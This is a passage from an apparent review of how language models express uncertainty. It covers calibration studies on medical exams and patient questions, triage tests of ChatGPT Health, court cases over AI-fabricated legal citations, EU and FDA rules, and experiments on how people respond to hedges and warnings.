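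OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 instead reports the share of responses with incorrect information, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a reposted news article. That share was up to 10.9% without web browsing and 5.8% with it. The article calls these figures similar to Anthropic's "hallucination rates around 90 percent". But Anthropic's figures are honesty scores, where higher is better, so the article mistakes the share of good replies for the share of bad ones. Even without this error, the two companies' figures would not be comparable, because they come from different questions.

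### Conversations, web search and the mix of questions

The improvement on AA-Omniscience is on questions that have an answer, which the model either knows or doesn't. It doesn't show that the same models would ask for a child's weight before giving a dose. AbstentionBench includes questions that lack necessary information, but the models it tested are old, and Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The experiment by Yang and Wu described earlier included a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, but no one had labelled which cases it should have declined.

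These tests also grade only a single reply to a single question. In a longer conversation, a parent may mention the child's weight three messages after asking for the dose, give two different weights, or insist on a number after the model has declined. A model that abstains correctly at first could still give a dangerous dose if the parent insists, and none of these tests would detect it. AbstentionBench gives the same credit for "I don't know" as for asking for the child's weight.

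Web search changes which questions a model should decline. OpenAI's figures suggest that browsing roughly halves the share of responses with errors, presumably because the model can look up facts it never learned. But it can't look up a child's weight, and it may find an outdated leaflet or two sources that disagree. An evaluator would have to include such cases to test whether a model with search declines when it should.

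Finally, a test with many unanswerable questions makes abstention look more precise than it will be in use. Suppose a model declines 60% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. If half the questions in a test are unanswerable, 92% of the model's abstentions are justified. If one in ten of a pharmacy chatbot's questions is unanswerable, the figure falls to 57%, and the other 43% of abstentions send users to a pharmacist with questions the chatbot could have answered.

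## Overconfident advice in medicine, law and finance

A wrong answer does more damage when it gives the user no reason to check it. In medicine, researchers have compared models' stated confidence with exam answer keys and doctors' judgements. In law, courts have recorded what happened when people relied on cases a chatbot had invented.

### Stated confidence on medical exams

The most accurate models in MedAbstain never abstained, so a stated confidence may be the only warning a user gets. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, tested whether that warning is accurate. Six models each received 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After every answer, a second prompt showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its certainty from 0 (definitely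 uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain).

| Model | Correct | Wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.127 |

Boie and colleagues write that an ECE of 0.10 means a "confidently wrong" recommendation in at least one in ten decisions, but that doesn't follow from the measure. A model that is always right and always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.10 and makes no mistakes. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right half the time has the same ECE, but makes none of its many mistakes with high confidence.

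The claim is closer to the truth for a model that is overconfident at every confidence level. Its accuracy plus its ECE then equals its average stated confidence, which can't exceed 100%, so an ECE of 0.10 implies that at least 10% of its answers are wrong. Gemini's accuracy and ECE add up to 99.8%. If it was overconfident throughout, it stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer, and nearly all its mistakes were confident ones. But GPT-5-nano made 60% more mistakes than Gemini with almost the same ECE, and Claude made more mistakes than Gemini with the lowest ECE. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model is confidently wrong has to count its wrong answers above a chosen confidence level.

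Average ECE across the six models ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues suggest that some specialties have clearer right answers or appear more often in training data, but they tested neither explanation and didn't control for difficulty.

With 100 questions per specialty, chance also explains part of the range, in addition to the small-sample bias described earlier. If Gemini were equally accurate in all 20 specialties, its measured accuracies would still have a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 3.3, so there is little evidence that Gemini's accuracy differs between specialties. For GPT-4o it was 6.5, compared with 3.5 expected from chance, so at least some of the differences are probably real. Boie and colleagues are right to want calibration reported by specialty, but ranking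 the specialties reliably would take many more questions.

### Patients' questions about their scans

Patients who read a scan report online want to know what it means for them, a question with no answer key. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,000 such questions, written for the study about 200 hospital reports. Each model answered every question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers.

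The correlation between confidence and marks was at most 0.124, so confidence explained at most about 1.5% of the variation in marks. Shin and colleagues call this a calibration deficit, although a correlation is closer to a measure of discrimination. The correlation was low partly because the confidence scores hardly varied. GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a 9, and Grok gave 69% of its answers a 10. A confidence threshold of 8 would have filtered out almost none of GPT-4o mini's answers, and 16.1% of those that remained were inadequate, the same share as among all its answers.

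Gemini marked 146 answers as serious errors according to the per-model counts (the abstract gives 131), and 129 of the 146 had a confidence of 8 or more. Shin and colleagues conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to safety. Their figures for Claude are slightly more encouraging. They imply that only about 3% of Claude's answers had a confidence below 8, but these included 10 of its 26 serious errors, so withholding them would have removed more than a third of the serious errors. Twenty-six errors are too few to rely on, but the result suggests that rare low scores can be worth acting on even when the overall correlation is close to zero.

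Gemini's marks may also be unreliable. Four radiologists reviewed a random sample of 1,200 answers and accepted as accurate 102 that Gemini had marked as ambiguous. Gemini gave negative marks to about 9% of all answers, or about 110 in a sample of that size, so the radiologists seem to have overturned most of them. Even a good confidence score will correlate poorly with marks that are often wrong.

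A model can sound well informed and still contradict its source. In one case, the report on an 87-year-old patient described "no relevant change" and confirmed no fracture, but after receiving the patient's age, a model described a rib fracture and gave advice on managing it.

### Questions that invite a bad answer

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 health questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 30% of the 250 answers as somewhat problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic, according to HealthDay (2026). An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm.

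BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the press release for the study, describes the chatbots' answers as consistently confident, with few caveats. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

The low refusal count, two in 250 questions, is a poor measure of abstention. Meta AI may have declined because it classed the requests as harmful, which would make them safety refusals rather than responses to uncertainty. Many of the other questions needed a correction more than a refusal. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, gives an example in The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice*: "Which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer?" A good reply would challenge the assumption that any can, but counting refusals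 would miss such a reply.

The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the problem by writing questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. Experts rated 32% of the answers to open-ended questions as highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions. The study also used free versions of the chatbots that are now more than a year and a half old.

Some accounts of the study overstate how bad the chatbots' answers were. The press release lists 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) as highly problematic, but all five chatbots together gave only 49 such answers, and Eickhoff gives 58% as Grok's share of problematic answers of either kind. Marcus writes in *Please don’t trust your chatbot for medical advice* that nearly half of all the answers were highly problematic, but the share was about a fifth.

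Newer chatbots did better on less provocative questions about a wrist injury. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, 8 of 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none gave potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each produced four of the inaccurate or misleading answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity produced none. The topic, wording and models all differ from those in Tiller's study, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

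### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day test that began two days later and used 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, comments from friends or family, and barriers to care. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now.

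In 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (52%), the model told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital. It overestimated the urgency in 65% of replies about cases that patients could have monitored at home, though it never told these patients to go to the emergency department.

The 64 replies came from only four cases, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 replies about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the chatbot never underestimated the urgency. The 52% error rate therefore mainly reflects how the chatbot handles one kind of asthma attack.

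The asthma replies mistakenly treated proof of an emergency as necessary before a patient goes to hospital. One described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then added that the "findings don't prove immediate respiratory failure". If missing an emergency does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary visit, as in the earlier example, a 2% risk of an emergency is enough to justify going.

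Ramaswamy and colleagues also requested a confidence score in the prompt but didn't analyse the scores, so their study can't show whether low confidence would have flagged the errors.

The researchers found a fault in a built-in form of deferral, a banner that directs people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. For a patient who had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method, the banner appeared in all 16 replies. When the researchers added normal blood test results to the same case, it appeared in none of the replies. Across 14 suicide-related cases, it appeared in only four, and less reliably for patients who had identified a method than for one who hadn't.

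### How the answer format changes the error rate

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the 52% comes from the test itself. The original prompt required a single-letter answer, ruled out clarifying questions and limited the chatbot to the information in the message. The researchers gave six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, one version of each of the 60 cases in four formats. The table shows how often the models underestimated the urgency of the four emergencies.

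| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Urgency underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 20.8% |

Two language models acted as judges and sorted the free-text replies into the four levels. For the rewritten cases, every free-text reply counted as an error told the patient to be seen the same day. The scale had no level for same-day care, so the judges put these replies under "24 to 48 hours". About 60% of all free-text replies to the rewritten cases gave conditional advice, such as going to hospital if a glucose reading was above a certain level. The test ended after one message, so replies couldn't get credit for a plan that depended on the patient's next message.

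In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 replies when it had to answer with a letter, and recommended emergency care in all 25 replies when it could write freely.

These results make the 52% a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues never tested it, and their main comparison used only one of the 16 versions of each case. In the original data, ChatGPT Health made one error in four on those versions. Across all the versions, it failed to send the ketoacidosis patients to hospital in 5 of 32 replies. Other models can make the same mistake. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 versions of one ketoacidosis case with the original prompt, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus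 4.6 did so only nine times. Three physicians working with Ramaswamy classed the asthma case as an emergency, but the physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro thought another view was also defensible.

OpenAI objected that the study didn't represent how people use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access to it. Ramaswamy and colleagues put the number of users in the millions.

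Chatbots have also recognised typical emergencies in other tests. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency patients to hospital, including those with a stroke, sepsis and an ectopic pregnancy. The British health service's online symptom checker missed one of the five, a patient with a sudden form of glaucoma, and recommended a call with a nurse.

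### Invented legal authorities

References are easier to grade than medical advice because a case or paper either exists or doesn't. Models fabricate references in medicine too. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated between 18% and 50% of its references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so it fabricated none for those.

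*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of questions about US federal court cases and Llama 2 on 88%. Commercial legal research tools retrieve real documents before they answer, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that vendors have marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

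Newer models haven't steadily improved at citing legal sources accurately. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) checked every citation from successive OpenAI models against two legal databases. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose again in later models. Newer models also put more citations in each document, which gives lawyers more to check.

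Magesh and colleagues measured the share of questions with a hallucination, while the 1.23% is a share of citations. If each citation independently has a 1.23% chance of being false, a document with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation, and a document with 60 has a 52% chance.

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and court decision that models mentioned in their essays. The annotator classed 66.9% of the mentions of court decisions as hallucinations, compared with 14.8% of the mentions of laws. This gap fits the argument that models guess most about rarely repeated facts, since many texts repeat the wording of a law but most court decisions appear in few texts, though the study didn't test that explanation.

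### What courts have recorded

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases. The court found that 14 of them did not exist. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

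Asking a model to check its own work also failed in a Louisiana case. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven fabricated or misrepresented quotations in the filing and fined him $1,000.

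Some courts have imposed much larger penalties. In December 2025, an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The partner told the court she knew AI could hallucinate but didn't know it could invent cases. Oregon's appeals court has set a rate of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. At that rate, the fine for one brief with at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations would have been $16,500, but the court capped it at $10,000, according to Law&Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI*.

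*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. In June 2026 it held about 1,600 examples from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States. By October, a public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts can't provide an error rate, because they omit false citations that nobody noticed and nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. Some of the growth may also come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

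In Canada, 81% of such decisions concern people who represented themselves, according to Sud.ua's *Canadian Lawyer Fined $31,000 for Fabricated AI Court Precedents* (2026). People without a lawyer may get worse answers from a model than lawyers do. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* predicts that people who describe a claim in everyday language will often include a mistaken legal assumption, which the model will then accept and build on.

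### What a test of financial advice would need

None of these studies tested investment, tax or debt advice, so their error rates can't be applied to it. AA-Omniscience includes business questions, but it tests factual knowledge, not the ability to judge whether a loan or fund suits the person asking.

Evaluators can grade an answer about a tax deadline the same way they grade a legal citation, if they update the correct answer when the rules change. Advice about debts or pensions usually depends on facts the user hasn't given, such as income, other debts or when they will need the money, so an evaluator would have to check whether the model asks for those facts.

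Investment forecasts are harder to grade, because sound advice can lose money. A diversified fund may do worse than a single share over the next year and still have been the better recommendation for someone who couldn't afford a large loss. Checking a stated confidence also takes many forecasts. If a model gives 60% confidence to 100 independent forecasts and is perfectly calibrated, about 50 to 70 of them could come true. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so 100 forecasts about the same month provide much less evidence than 100 independent ones.

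### Errors in tests and harm to people

All the medical error rates above come from tests in which no patient acted on the answers, whereas the legal sanctions are documented harm. In the Flycatcher case, the client lost by default because of a brief the lawyer wrote. Other parties and the courts also spend time looking for cases that don't exist. But a false citation doesn't always change the outcome. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

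Documented medical harm is much harder to find. Marcus relays a *New York Times* report that AI misled a friend's father about his leukaemia. The father has since died and his son blames the AI, but a single account can't establish what the father would have decided without it. Gizmodo reports that families have also sued OpenAI over its chatbots' alleged role in relatives' suicidal thinking, though these allegations concern safety guardrails more than miscalibrated confidence.

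The difference between law and medicine may depend more on who checks the advice than on how often it causes harm. In a lawsuit, the opponent has a reason to look up every citation, and the judge publishes the result. Nobody does the same for a patient who stays at home on a chatbot's advice. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 78 studies and found that 89% used benchmarks or simulated work. Only nine examined models in real clinical use, and only nine described any monitoring after release.

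OpenAI estimates that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). If bad advice seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would be more than 2,300 people a week, and almost none of those cases would appear in a published study.

### What the rules require

Court rules make the person who files a document responsible for checking it. The judge in the Flycatcher case held that the lawyer would have broken the rules simply by submitting cases without reading them. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty for lawyers. Under rules like these, a lawyer has to check a cited case whether the model reports 60% or 99% confidence in it.

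The EU AI Act regulates the system itself, but its main requirements apply only to uses that it classes as high-risk. These include emergency patient triage, credit scoring, AI that helps judges research the law, and many medical devices. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about a symptom or a pension. Three articles bear on confidence:

- Article 13 requires providers to state the system's tested accuracy, the metrics they used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.
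- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life.

None of the three duties requires a confidence score or mentions calibration. A provider could declare an accuracy of 90% and still display 99% confidence beside every answer. A regulator might object that such scores prevent people from interpreting the output correctly, but the Act sets no limit on calibration error. These duties also don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as triage and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own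 safety rules, such as medical devices.

Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is not legally binding, so it can recommend calibrated confidence but can't require it. Federal law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A confidence score of 99% with no explanation wouldn't meet that condition, however well calibrated it was. The exemption doesn't cover software that makes recommendations to patients, but the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, has said that some software can provide health information without FDA regulation. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that health chatbots may need a safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do, and should at least have to pass an outside test of how they handle emergencies.

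## How people act on a model's expressed uncertainty

A confidence score helps a reader only if it leads to a better decision. If someone would take a second tablet whether a chatbot reported 95% or 55% confidence that it was safe, the score makes no difference to the decision, however well calibrated it is.

### Accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Anything that lowers trust in correct and wrong advice alike tends to reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so it can make decisions worse.

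Suppose a dosing chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them correct. The operator then adds a stern warning to every answer, and readers accept fewer of the answers.

| | Accepted, before → after | Rejected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 90 correct answers | 85 → 65 | 5 → 25 |
| 10 wrong answers | 8 → 5 | 2 → 5 |

Readers relied appropriately on 87 answers before the warning and on 70 after it. The warning stopped three people from following wrong advice, but it made another 20 reject correct advice. The warning is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more than about 6.7 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. This may be true when the wrong advice could lead to an overdose, but it is unlikely when the correct advice was to go to hospital.

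### What readers infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

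| Questions and model | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Short answers, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the readers could tell them apart only slightly better than chance. With GPT-3.5, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better calibrated than the rest.

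Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. This is probably due in part to the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would look overconfident on such a test. The selection doesn't explain the low AUROC as well, because the test had plenty of right and wrong answers to tell apart.

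In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, at three lengths. Readers were most confident when the explanation said "I am sure", less confident with "I am somewhat sure" and least confident with "I am not sure". Their confidence also rose with length, although the extra text didn't help them identify errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence that gave only the answer and the level of confidence. An operator who adds a paragraph of reasoning to every answer may therefore increase trust in wrong answers.

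Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matches its wording to its confidence, by keeping only the responses where the two matched. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the questions did not. Learning that an answer is doubtful is of little use to readers who have no better source. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. In the first experiment and the unfiltered second one, when they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

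### Hedges in answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 US online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

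| Group | All questions | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, no hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges raised people's overall accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges raised it by less, and that gain was not statistically significant. Even with first-person hedges, people who saw a wrong answer from the AI were much more likely to give that answer than people who worked without AI.

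First-person and impersonal hedges may affect readers differently because readers explain the doubt differently. Participants who saw first-person hedges more often attributed them to the system's own limits (20.7% versus 7.4%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedging still helped because the system was wrong half the time and readers trusted it too much. It might help less with a more accurate system. Within the impersonal group, a hedge raised readers' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. At those rates, random hedging improves decisions only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the limit is about 69%.

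These limits are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, and the comparison between groups in the table shows no loss on correct answers. But the limits are a reason not to assume that random hedges would help users of a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

Later work relies heavily on this early experiment. Boie and colleagues cite no other source for their statement that communicating uncertainty can reduce overreliance. Later research supports the broader point that small cues in an answer affect reliance. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

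### Trials with doctors and the public

Doctors who know that models make mistakes can still follow a wrong suggestion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

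Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases for physicians with error-free recommendations and 76.1% for the others. Consulting the model was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

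If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. A model that made such errors in 10% of cases would then lower their average score by about three points, compared with a model that made none. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better without it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the study, 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the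 recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested both cues together, so it can't separate their effects. But the benchmark figure was the same for every case, so physicians could use only the case rating to decide which recommendations to distrust. The rating may work less well in practice than in the trial, because other models might easily detect an error that a researcher inserted but miss a misconception they share with ChatGPT.

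The main evidence about the public comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a preregistered randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* that tested whether chatbots help people work out what condition they might have and what to do about it. According to the passage Marcus quotes, participants using a model identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

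Marcus blames the conversation more than the models' medical knowledge, because patients don't know which details to give a chatbot and aren't prompted for them. If he is right, displaying a better confidence score would fix only part of the problem. A model can correctly estimate the probability of a migraine from the symptoms a patient reports, but the patient may not have mentioned a stiff neck, which would change the advice.

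### Five ways to show doubt

A system can express the same doubt in several ways. The examples below are invented replies to someone asking how long they have to appeal a court decision.

| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 30 days (70% confidence) | Doesn't explain where the 70% comes from |
| Verbal grade | Probably 30 days | Readers attach different numbers to "probably" |
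| Marked passage | The system highlights "30 days" in its reply | Can't mark something the reply left out |
| Range of options | 30 or 60 days | The reader may pick the one they prefer |
| Reason and next step | The deadline depends on the court, which the first page of your decision names. Work to 30 days until you have checked. | The reason may be wrong |

Percentages are precise, but people often misread them. In the medical-question experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), several participants complained that they couldn't tell how the system calculated its uncertainty values. Still, Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which showing an AI system's numerical confidence improved people's performance at classifying text and answering questions. They also describe promising results from highlighting the uncertain parts of computer code and search answers.

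A cautious-looking list of options can mislead even specialists. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Step-by-step reasoning from the model improved their diagnoses most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice. A list may make a wrong diagnosis seem plausible without giving the radiologist any reasoning to check.

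That result seems to conflict with the finding that explanations increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones. The readers' expertise may account for the difference. A radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan, but most people in the other experiments could check an explanation only by looking for sources or contradictions.

Giving a reason and a next step tells the reader how to resolve the doubt, but a model can invent the reason. Steyvers and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to sound unsure about the correct answer that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. The model produced the reason that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The stated reason should therefore come from something the system has found, such as a missing fact or two official sources that disagree.

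These experiments used different tasks and different readers, so their results can't be used to rank the five formats. An operator would have to test the formats on its own users and measure how often those users accept correct and wrong answers in each one.

### What "likely" means

Steyvers and colleagues note that verbal expressions of probability are easy to use but imprecise. A reader who sees "likely" learns roughly which direction the probability lies in but has to supply the number. Readers draw on what they already expect, so those who think of side effects as rare may take "a likely side effect" to mean a lower probability than "likely to rain". The seriousness of the outcome can also influence the number they choose.

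Suppose a chatbot writes that a treatment is "likely" to be safe to combine with another medicine. One reader reasonably takes this to mean 60% and another 95%. If combining them is sensible only when the probability of safety is above 90%, the first reader will phone a pharmacist and the second will take both. The model's use of "likely" may not correspond to either figure, since language models themselves attach distorted probabilities to such words.

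The word "likely" in "This is likely a virus" can also mean either the probability of the diagnosis or doubt about the answer. Writing "about 7 in 10 people with these symptoms have a virus" avoids both problems if the system has evidence for the figure.

### Warnings on every answer

Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every conversation. Because the line appears whether an answer is right or wrong, it can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

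A selective warning can help readers decide which answers to check. Suppose a system gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong, and attaches a warning to 7 of those 10 and to 9 of the 90 correct ones. An answer with a warning then has a 56% chance of being correct, and an answer without one has a 96% chance, compared with 90% for all answers. The reader has to check only the 16 answers with warnings instead of all 100.

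In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, many participants checked the answers even when the system showed no uncertainty, because they already knew that AI makes mistakes. The experiment's prominent checking tools may also have encouraged them. Other participants trusted the system completely, and one wrote that "AI was enough". A general warning could still be useful to someone who has never heard that chatbots make things up.

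Readers may also discount a warning if they think it serves the company. A few participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues believed the hedges were there to avoid liability, or that the system had to add a caveat to any medical advice. A hedge gives a user who believes this little reason to check the answer.

More detailed warnings might work better. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about general and health-specific risks, but participants read scripted conversations, and the experiment measured how confident they felt about when to rely on a chatbot. People can feel more confident without making better choices. Participants also saw the risk information only once, so the experiment can't show whether readers would start to ignore the messages after seeing them every day.

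### After the system declines

A user who gets no answer may ask a pharmacist or lawyer, reword the question until the model answers, or try another chatbot. The earlier calculation of the loss from an abstention depends on which of these the user does.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some evidence on whether people look elsewhere when a model is unsure, although its system always gave an answer. In the first-person group, participants drew on their own internet search for 34.1% of final answers when the AI had hedged, compared with 23.0% when it had not. Hedging therefore led some people to search for themselves, but most still didn't. People's reports of what they did are also unreliable. Across the three groups with AI, participants reported reading the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%.

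First-person hedges also reduced people's desire to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal hedges did not. A company competing for users therefore has an incentive to choose impersonal wording, even though it protected people less from wrong answers. If even a hedge puts people off, a system that often declines to answer may lose users to one that rarely does.

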